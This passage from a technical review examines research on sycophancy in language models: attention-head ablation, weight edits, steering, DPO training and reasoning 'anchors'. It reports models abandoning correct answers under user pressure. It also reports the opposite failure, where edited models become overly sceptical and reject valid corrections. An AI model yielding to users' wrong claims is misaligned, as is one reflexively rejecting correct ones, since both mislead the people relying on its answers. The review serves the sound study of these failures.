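In the opinion-head experiments, the screens kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so plain accuracy starts at 100% and cannot rise. It would therefore reflect any correct answers that an edit spoiled, but not any wrong answers that it corrected.

The screens also narrow the range of knowledge tested. Swapping letters and text excludes answers that the model holds less securely and might lose more easily, while requiring that a wrong opinion change the answer probably excludes its most secure knowledge. High plain accuracy on the remaining multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of how well the model handles arithmetic, coding or conversation.

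A more basic problem is that the plain prompts contain no claim from the user, so removing a head that only carries such claims would not change plain accuracy. The closer a head comes to carrying only users' claims, the less plain accuracy can measure the harm of removing it.

### When the user is right

The main worry is that the heads that carry users' wrong opinions also carry their right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stating an opinion raises the logit of the user's option by 6 relative to the others, and that ablating the opinion heads reduces this increase to 1. In the helium example, the logit of (D) is 4 higher than that of (B) before the user gives an opinion. The user's claim puts (B) ahead by 2 in the original model, but the edit works here and keeps (D) ahead by 3.

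Now suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, and the model wrongly prefers (A), oxygen, to (C), nitrogen, by 2. The user says "I believe the answer is (C)". In the unedited model, nitrogen moves ahead by 4, which corrects the mistake. In the edited model, oxygen stays ahead by 1, so the model still answers wrongly. The edit lowers the measured sycophancy rate without changing plain accuracy on either question.

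The main experiments of Chen, Ying and colleagues used only wrong opinions, so they don't show whether the same heads also carry correct ones. They probably do. The heads responded to a bare "The answer is (B)" as well as to a user's belief, and nothing in the results suggests that their response depends on whether a claim is true. Ma, Zou and colleagues also found that the heads involved in yielding to pressure overlap with those involved in correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence.

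Repeating the head-by-head patching on questions that the model gets wrong, with a user who states the right answer, would show whether the edit also blocks correct claims. If the same early heads scored highly, ablating them should block correct and incorrect claims alike. If other heads carried the correct claims, the edit could be much more selective than feared.

### Measured losses in useful updating

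Shapira and colleagues measured this harm most directly. They estimated how much zeroing each weight in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would reduce the probability of sycophantic replies, and how much it would disturb neutral answers and general instruction-following. They protected the weights that mattered most for the neutral examples, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights that contributed most to sycophancy. Neither set of examples included a user or source giving a correct answer.

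On held-out questions with the original wording, the edit lowered the rate at which Llama gave in from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing random weights of similar magnitude left it at 57.4%. The edited models scored close to the originals on reading, factual recall and coding benchmarks. They could still infer the meaning of arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost their general ability to learn from context.

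They did respond less to correct claims. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds towards the claimed answer, before and after the edit.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Reduction | Qwen before | Qwen after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 50% | 19.06 | 13.29 | 30% |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |
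| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 40% | 24.97 | 15.91 | 36% |

In Llama, the edit weakened the model's response to correct claims more than its response to incorrect ones. In Qwen, it weakened the response to incorrect claims more, but the response to correct claims still fell by between a quarter and a third. The comparison between correct and incorrect claims is rough because they involve different questions, with the model starting from a wrong answer in the first two rows and a right one in the last two. Even so, the edit clearly damaged the model's ability to accept a correction, although it passed the usual benchmarks.

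The two behaviours may be partly separable. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with freshly sampled sycophancy examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so they would have found much more than a third if the two behaviours depended on identical weights. A natural next experiment would be to add accurate corrections to the examples that the method protects. If sycophancy still fell and the model still responded to corrections, the overlap would be an avoidable result of how the weights were chosen.

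A similar trade-off appears between whole models. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look better on a sycophancy score alone, but part of its advantage comes from changing its answer less often whatever the source.

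### Correcting itself after "Are you sure?"

Content-free pushback can also help a model, by prompting it to reconsider a wrong answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often models abandoned right answers and how often they repaired wrong ones after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a is the accuracy before pushback, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

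change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

When Qwen3-4B could write replies of up to 1,024 tokens, it started at 66.0% accuracy, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. The corrections raised accuracy by 14.7 points and the abandoned answers lowered it by 9.0, for a net gain of 5.7. An edit that made the model keep every answer would eliminate sycophancy but also lose this 5.7-point gain.

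Lee came close to such an edit by steering the residual stream at layer 18. The steering direction came from the difference between runs in which the model kept a right answer and runs in which it gave one up. At one strength, the rate of abandoning right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, and the rate of correcting wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Random directions had no systematic effect. To save computing time, Lee read the answers before the model had reasoned about the challenge, so the trade-off might differ in full replies. Lee also steered the model rather than editing particular heads, and the learned direction had little or no useful effect in Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

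Pinpoint tuning seems to have the same drawback, since the published accuracies imply that Llama-2-13B became much less likely to correct its wrong answers after pushback. Neither result shows whether a model accepts an answer the user supplies. A model could keep its answer when a user expresses doubt without explaining why, and still respond well to a specific correction.

### Scepticism learned in training

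In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how often models accept a correction that states the right answer after different kinds of training. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure". After fine-tuning on examples that taught them to disagree with incorrect prompts, Llama-2-7B accepted 35.2% of these corrections, Mistral-7B 27.4% and Qwen2.5-7B 46.7%.

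The published comparison doesn't include the unmodified models with an ordinary prompt. In the nearest baseline, the three unmodified models were told to think step by step and accepted 75.2%, 60.9% and 73.3%. The gap suggests that the fine-tuning caused much of the rejection, but the different prompt might account for some of it. Beigi and colleagues also used pinpoint tuning as a baseline for resisting pushback, but they give no acceptance rate for it.

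The paper's own method avoided most of this overcorrection. It searches for reasoning steps that reduce the model's uncertainty about the correct answer, then uses reinforcement learning to reward those steps. The resulting models accepted 72.1%, 64.8% and 79.6% of correct suggestions. They also answered 43% to 50% of questions correctly when the user supplied false information, compared with 20% to 24% after the anti-sycophancy fine-tuning. Training can therefore improve both resistance to wrong claims and acceptance of right ones, at least when it changes how a model reasons and isn't restricted to a few components.

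A model can be too sceptical without any deliberate edit. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims about associations. Because a single accuracy figure can hide a strong bias towards either response, Chang scores models separately on accepting valid claims and rejecting invalid ones, and sycophancy edits should be evaluated the same way.

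Chang also proposes checking whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. The check rejects an answer that matches the user's hint if the reasoning contradicts that hint. This doesn't change the opinion heads, but it can still block a useful correction. For example, if the model's reasoning supports oxygen and the user persuades it to give the correct answer, nitrogen, the check will reject that answer.

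### Memory heads and context heads

Early research on conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt offered a simpler account, in which separate heads handle each source. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital of France. They identified memory heads, which recall the answer learned in training (Paris), and context heads, which retrieve the answer given in the prompt (Rome).

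Researchers found the context heads by path patching between the false statement and a version that replaced the false answer with an "unknown" token. They then zeroed the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use, either its memory or the prompt. Across eight models, removing heads that favoured the prompt raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that favoured memory raised the use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads selected on capital cities also had the intended effect on other relations, such as a country's official language.

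If opinion heads are part of the same system, removing them should make a model rely more on memory whenever the prompt disagrees with it. That helps when a user is wrong but would be harmful when a retrieved document corrects outdated knowledge. Jin and colleagues raised recall by an average of 6.2% on answers based on retrieved passages by removing heads that worked against the prompt. Someone trying to reduce sycophancy would probably remove heads that favor the prompt instead. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not explored how removing these heads affects the model's other abilities.

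Opinion heads differ from context heads. Context heads sit in the middle and late layers, and applying the output matrix directly to what they write often reveals the answer from the prompt. In that respect they resemble answer retrieval heads. Opinion heads act earlier and seem to carry a reference that this method can't read. Information from a document might reach the late heads without passing through the opinion heads, in which case ablating the opinion heads would do less harm. Testing the edited model on questions it can answer only from a supplied document would show whether this alternative route is enough.

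Later work casts doubt on this clean division by showing that a head's role can depend on the other text in the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested Gemma-2B on prompts containing either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph of false evidence. They selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained the single sentence. With the paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead, by 0.17 and 0.13.

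Removing more heads did not always help more. In the paragraph version, removing the single best head raised the probability of the answer from memory from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each removal had helped on its own. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, so their individual effects needn't add up.

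Tests of opinion heads on short claims may therefore not predict how an edit affects the model's handling of longer arguments or documents. The formats that Chen, Ying and colleagues compared differ in wording and in whether the claim names an answer, but none includes a supporting argument. Li, Chen and Tong choose only heads whose effect never goes in the wrong direction across several kinds of conflict. A similar rule for sycophancy would remove a head only if ablating it reduced wrong agreement without reducing the use of correct opinions or reliable documents. Few heads might qualify, which would suggest that these behaviours are hard to separate.

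### Removing a whole head or only its response to the opinion

Ablation and patching remove different amounts of what a head does. Write a head's output in the opinion run as

output with opinion = output on the plain prompt + change caused by the opinion

Zero ablation removes both terms, while patching from the plain run removes only the second, which keeps whatever information the head carries about the question.

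That selectivity depends on having a matching prompt without the opinion. In ordinary conversation, the user's belief may be mixed with facts the model needs, so it may be unclear what the matching prompt should contain. Removing "I think it's an allergic reaction, because the rash began after I took penicillin" would delete both a guess and a useful observation.

This selectivity also does not distinguish right opinions from wrong ones. Patching from the plain run removes the user's mistake in the helium example, and it would remove the user's correction in the nitrogen example just as thoroughly.

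One compromise is to weaken the opinion's effect without removing it. In the invented examples, halving the push from 6 to 3 leaves helium ahead by 1 and puts nitrogen ahead by 1, so the model answers both questions correctly. This works because the model favored its right answer more strongly than its wrong one, which real models don't always do. In Lee's experiments, Qwen3-4B changed 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given at least 90% probability, even when it could write a full reply.

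Another option is to apply the edit only when the model's first answer is probably right. Lee tried this with classifiers that predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.81. Steering Qwen3-4B based on their predictions improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used perfect knowledge of which answers were right. Most of the possible benefit depends on knowing when to believe the user, and the opinion heads may not contain that information.

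## Whether the mechanism stays compact in larger models, after further training and in long answers

Removing a few heads changes a model's behaviour only if the rest of the network can't compensate. Larger models have more heads that could do so. Further training can change how strongly a head affects the answer, and when a model reasons in writing, the user's opinion can affect it at hundreds of tokens. Chen, Ying and colleagues studied opinion heads only in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so most of the evidence on larger models comes from Pandey's tests of the heads that respond when a user is wrong.

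### Removing heads from a 70-billion-parameter model

Pandey tested these shared heads as a group, using patching and mean ablation. The patching figures show how far patching the heads closed the gap between runs with a correct opinion and runs with a wrong one. Positive figures in the table are in the direction Pandey's account predicts.

| Model | Shared heads | Patching shared heads | Patching random heads | Ablating shared heads | Ablating random heads |
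|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57 of 5,120 | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 of 5,120 | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Pandey concludes that at 70 billion parameters the shared heads are sufficient but no longer necessary, because other pathways can do the same work.

A head can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Suppose a model rejects a user's claim whenever the signal against it reaches 2, and two heads each add 3 to that signal. Removing either head leaves 3, so the model still rejects the claim and neither head is necessary. Inserting either head's output into a run that has no such signal also gives 3, so either head is sufficient.

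Self-repair can produce the same pattern if the second head normally writes nothing but writes 3 when the first head is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) describes this kind of compensation by later components, and Pandey cites it to explain the 70B results. The logit difference can help distinguish self-repair from two heads that are always active. Removing one of two active heads halves the signal even though the answer stays the same, whereas self-repair keeps the signal at 3. Under self-repair, the signal would fall to 0 if researchers removed the first head and held the second at its original output.

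Redundancy hinders some edits more than others. Strengthening an error signal might require changing only one of the heads that carry it, but removing a user's opinion requires finding every head that can transmit it.

### How strong the evidence for redundancy is

The 70B results are weaker evidence for redundancy than Pandey suggests. In Llama-3.1-70B, mean ablation raised agreement with wrong users by 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to +17, so the data are compatible with both no effect and quite a large one.

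In Llama-3.3-70B, the ablation figure of −20.1% isn't close to zero, but its p-value of 1.0 suggests a one-sided test, in which even a large effect in the unexpected direction would count as a null result. Pandey attributes the small change in the agreement rate to the model's low starting rate of 3.5%, but a low rate leaves plenty of room for the predicted increase.

Zeroing the same 51 heads, however, moved the logit difference by 4.60 towards agreement, compared with 0.17 for random heads of matched output magnitude. The two methods may differ because mean ablation removes only the part of a head's output that varies between prompts, while zeroing also removes the average. The heads in this model may constantly push against agreement, whether or not the user is wrong. That would fit a general tendency to reject what users propose better than it would fit a signal that the user is wrong.

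The comparison across sizes also varies other factors. Pandey's rule for choosing which heads to ablate selected 6% of the heads in Gemma-2-2B but only about 1% in the 70B models. Model family is another possible explanation, because ablation still had a clear effect in Gemma-2-27B and the only failures at 70B were in two closely related Llama models. Testing Llama-3.1-8B would help separate the effect of size from that of family, but Pandey's group ablations didn't include it.

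The evidence that the shared heads are sufficient is also limited. Patching them closed only about 13% of the gap in the 70B models, so they contribute to the difference but are far from reproducing it on their own. In path patching on Llama-3.3-70B, the average shared head restored 2,248 times as much as the average other head. The ratio is that large mainly because the other heads had almost no direct effect, but they could still have an effect through later components.

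Pandey's remaining test, projection ablation, removes the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. It raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. Because the method removes the signal whichever component wrote it, it works despite redundancy but can't show that only a few heads wrote the signal.

### Other signs of a more spread-out mechanism

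Pandey ablated 16 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B one at a time. Ablating 14 of them changed what the shared heads wrote along the sycophancy direction. Ablating some late MLPs barely affected the heads but strongly affected the answer, in one case shifting the logit difference by 4.70. MLPs in this model therefore influence agreement without going through the shared heads, although removing an entire MLP layer also disrupts much else.

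In smaller models, the logit lens shows the gap between runs in which the model resists and runs in which it agrees narrowing in late layers, which Pandey interprets as an override. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap is widest at the final layer. Pandey takes this as a sign that the override has spread across many layers, but it could equally mean that there is no late override.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, examined 23 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained a classifier to predict sycophancy from as few MLP units as possible. It used 78 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These similar counts don't establish that the mechanism stays equally compact, because such a classifier tends to drop units that duplicate information from units already included.

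The intervention's measured effect on sycophancy was weaker in the larger Llama model (0.06) than in the smaller one (0.25). In the instruction-tuned Mistral models, it was stronger in the 24-billion-parameter model (0.24) than in the 7-billion-parameter one (0.07). Size alone doesn't seem to determine how strongly a small set of units controls sycophancy.

Searching for opinion heads in a 70B model would be more informative and is feasible. Pandey skipped head-by-head patching of large models because it would have taken at least 50 to 100 GPU hours per model, which is expensive for a small project but not for a well-funded laboratory.

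### What instruction tuning adds

Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads both exist in Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest answer retrieval heads were the same in the untuned and tuned models.

Instruction tuning seems to amplify the early heads that carry a proposed answer without changing the retrieval step. The ten early heads with the largest effects in the tuned model had an average patching score of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the untuned model. The answer retrieval heads averaged 0.118 in the tuned model and 0.117 in the untuned model.

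The doubling probably overstates the amplification, because the researchers chose the heads that were strongest after tuning. A regression across all early heads gives a slope of 1.33, a smaller increase. Prompt format could also account for part of the difference, because only the tuned model received its prompt in a chat template. Giving the tuned model the plain-text prompt would test this.

It makes sense that these heads predate instruction tuning, because reusing an answer already stated in the text helps a model predict what comes next. Sycophantic agreement may therefore depend on a useful ability that later training makes too strong.

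### Training that reduces sycophancy

Meta released Llama-3.3-70B as an update of Llama-3.1-70B, with the same base model but different post-training. Pandey used the pair as a natural experiment.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads in the top 72 for both tasks | 57 | 51 |
| Agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 49.5% | 30.5% |

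Pandey concludes that the update masked the circuit without removing it, and warns that prompts that restore the path to agreement could bring back the sycophancy.

The persistence of the heads doesn't justify this warning. According to Pandey, the shared heads detect that a user is wrong, and a model that stops being sycophantic should keep its error detector. The larger effect of removing the direction could mean that the new model relies more on the detector, which would be an improvement. To show a hidden tendency to agree, researchers would need to find the opposing signal that favours the user's answer. They could patch the opinion heads in both models and measure whether a stated opinion still pushes the logits as strongly in the newer one, even when the answer doesn't change.

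The counts of 57 and 51 also don't show that the same heads persisted. Each count comes from comparing two tasks within one model, so the two sets could contain different heads.

A second pair of models suggests that the overlap stays about the same whether sycophancy rises or falls, so it can't indicate how much sycophancy remains. Zephyr-7B is a version of Mistral-7B with additional preference training, and its sycophancy rate is 3.6 times as high. Yet Pandey's rank correlation for head importance hardly changed, from 0.846 to 0.848.

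### A controlled training experiment

Pandey also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it to be less sycophantic, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. In the 1,000 training pairs, the preferred reply disagreed with users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right. In a sham version, Pandey kept the prompts but randomly swapped which reply counted as preferred, to control for the effects of training in general.

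Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Pandey then tested whether a probe trained on sycophancy prompts could still detect false statements. The table shows the probe's AUROC.

| Model | Before training | After anti-sycophancy training | After sham training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

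Both changes are within the 0.05 margin that Pandey had set in advance for changes too small to matter. That margin is wide for Gemma, whose probe started only 0.174 above chance. The result is more convincing in Mistral, where a large change in behaviour left the probe almost unaffected.

The probe shows that information about falsehood survived, but it doesn't show which heads carry it or whether the model still uses it in the same way. Another of Pandey's tests suggests that the model uses this information differently after training. Before training, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral slightly widened the gap between its responses to true and false statements, but after training it reduced the gap by 18%. Repeating the head-by-head patching on the trained models would show whether the preference training weakened the opinion heads, strengthened the error signal or changed something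 later in the network.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found a similar stability in MLP units. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies, and compared the main directions of sycophancy-related activity before and after training. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the overlap was about 0.94 after DPO and 0.77 to 0.80 after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the representation of a behaviour, whereas reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses it.

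However, DPO hardly changed sycophancy. Training the model to be more sycophantic gave a score of 0.37 and training it to be less sycophantic gave 0.34, compared with 0.89 and 0.44 for supervised fine-tuning. A method that has little effect on a behaviour would be expected to preserve the representation behind it, so it would be fairer to compare the two methods at points where they had changed sycophancy by the same amount.

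### When agreement forms during the reasoning

Most studies of attention heads measure a single token, such as an answer letter or a "yes". A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so its last prompt token produces only the first word of that chain. The user's opinion can influence every later word, and the heads can also attend to what the model has already written.

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences at which reasoning models commit to a user's mistake. They tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science questions that each model usually answered correctly. In the test conversations, the user described a personal stake or some uncertainty before suggesting a wrong answer. The researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence, generated 20 continuations from each cut and calculated

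importance of a sentence = accuracy continuing from before it − accuracy continuing from after it

A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a "sycophantic anchor". In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami wrongly suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are typical of plate boundaries. The model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, than to the user's answer until it writes a sentence about the village. The log of the ratio of these probabilities then drops from +5.4 to −2.4.

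Linear probes for anchors were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% accurate at the end of the anchor sentence, against 50% by chance. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that agreement builds during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it.

The probe results don't rule out an early role for opinion heads. Every prompt contained the user's suggestion, so the heads could have carried it every time without helping a probe predict when the model would adopt it. The models also chose their words partly at random, so the same prompt could lead to either outcome, and even a perfect reading of the model's state at the end of the prompt could predict only the odds. In the smallest model, the probe already reached 68% before any reasoning, compared with 77% at the anchor.

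The number of anchors is also puzzling. In the distilled Llama model, the researchers counted 1,462 in 509 chains, or about 2.9 per chain. Accuracy can fall by at most 1 over a chain, so this many drops of 0.5 would require it to recover and fall again repeatedly. That doesn't fit the idea that one or two sentences commit the model to the wrong answer.

### Reasoning can correct or create sycophancy

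*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly without a suggestion, it adopted the user's wrong answer 50.5% of the time when answering directly and 25.1% when reasoning. Reasoning also lowered this rate in four of the other models, but raised it from 8.1% to 17.2% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model.

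The researchers then used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, to track the preference for the user's answer as three open-weight models reasoned. When reasoning changed the final answer, the preference shifted gradually in the same direction. This is partly because the researchers had grouped the examples by whether the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed with the user. The more useful finding is that the models already leaned towards the user's answer at the first output token. The user's opinion had evidently affected the models by then, and the reasoning could strengthen or undo that effect.

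How well single-token findings apply to long answers probably depends on the type of failure. Feng and colleagues examined sycophantic reasoning on factual questions and found that the most common pattern was inconsistency, where the reasoning supports another answer, or none, and the conclusion abruptly switches to the user's. Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads could cause that switch at the final answer much as they do in a direct reply. When the reasoning itself supports the wrong option, the answer retrieval heads may only be retrieving its conclusion, in which case ablating opinion heads at the final answer would be too late to correct the error.

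Ordinary patching is difficult here because two chains of thought have different words and lengths, so their positions don't match. Researchers could instead keep the written reasoning fixed and change only the user's opinion in the prompt. If the final answer changes, the opinion affects it directly. If the answer changes only when the reasoning is replaced, the opinion affects it through the written reasoning. Researchers could also ablate the opinion heads at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning or at the final answer to find out when they matter. Ablating them throughout the reasoning would affect hundreds of tokens, so the side effects could be much larger than those measured on a single-letter answer.

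### Models that outside researchers cannot open

The largest model in these component-level studies is Qwen2.5-72B. Shapira and colleagues had only behavioural evidence for closed models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Developers can run patching experiments on their own models, but the researchers who identified these heads and neurons lacked that access, so their work gives no direct evidence about which components produce sycophancy in current frontier models.

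Architecture could matter as much as size. Falcon-H1R-7B, one of the four reasoning models that Duszenko and colleagues tested, combines attention with state-space layers, which also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In this model, a simple classifier that used only the written words detected anchors better than probes of the residual stream. The researchers suggest the state-space layers hold the missing signal, though they did not probe them. If they are right, a search limited to attention heads could miss part of the route from the user's opinion to the answer.
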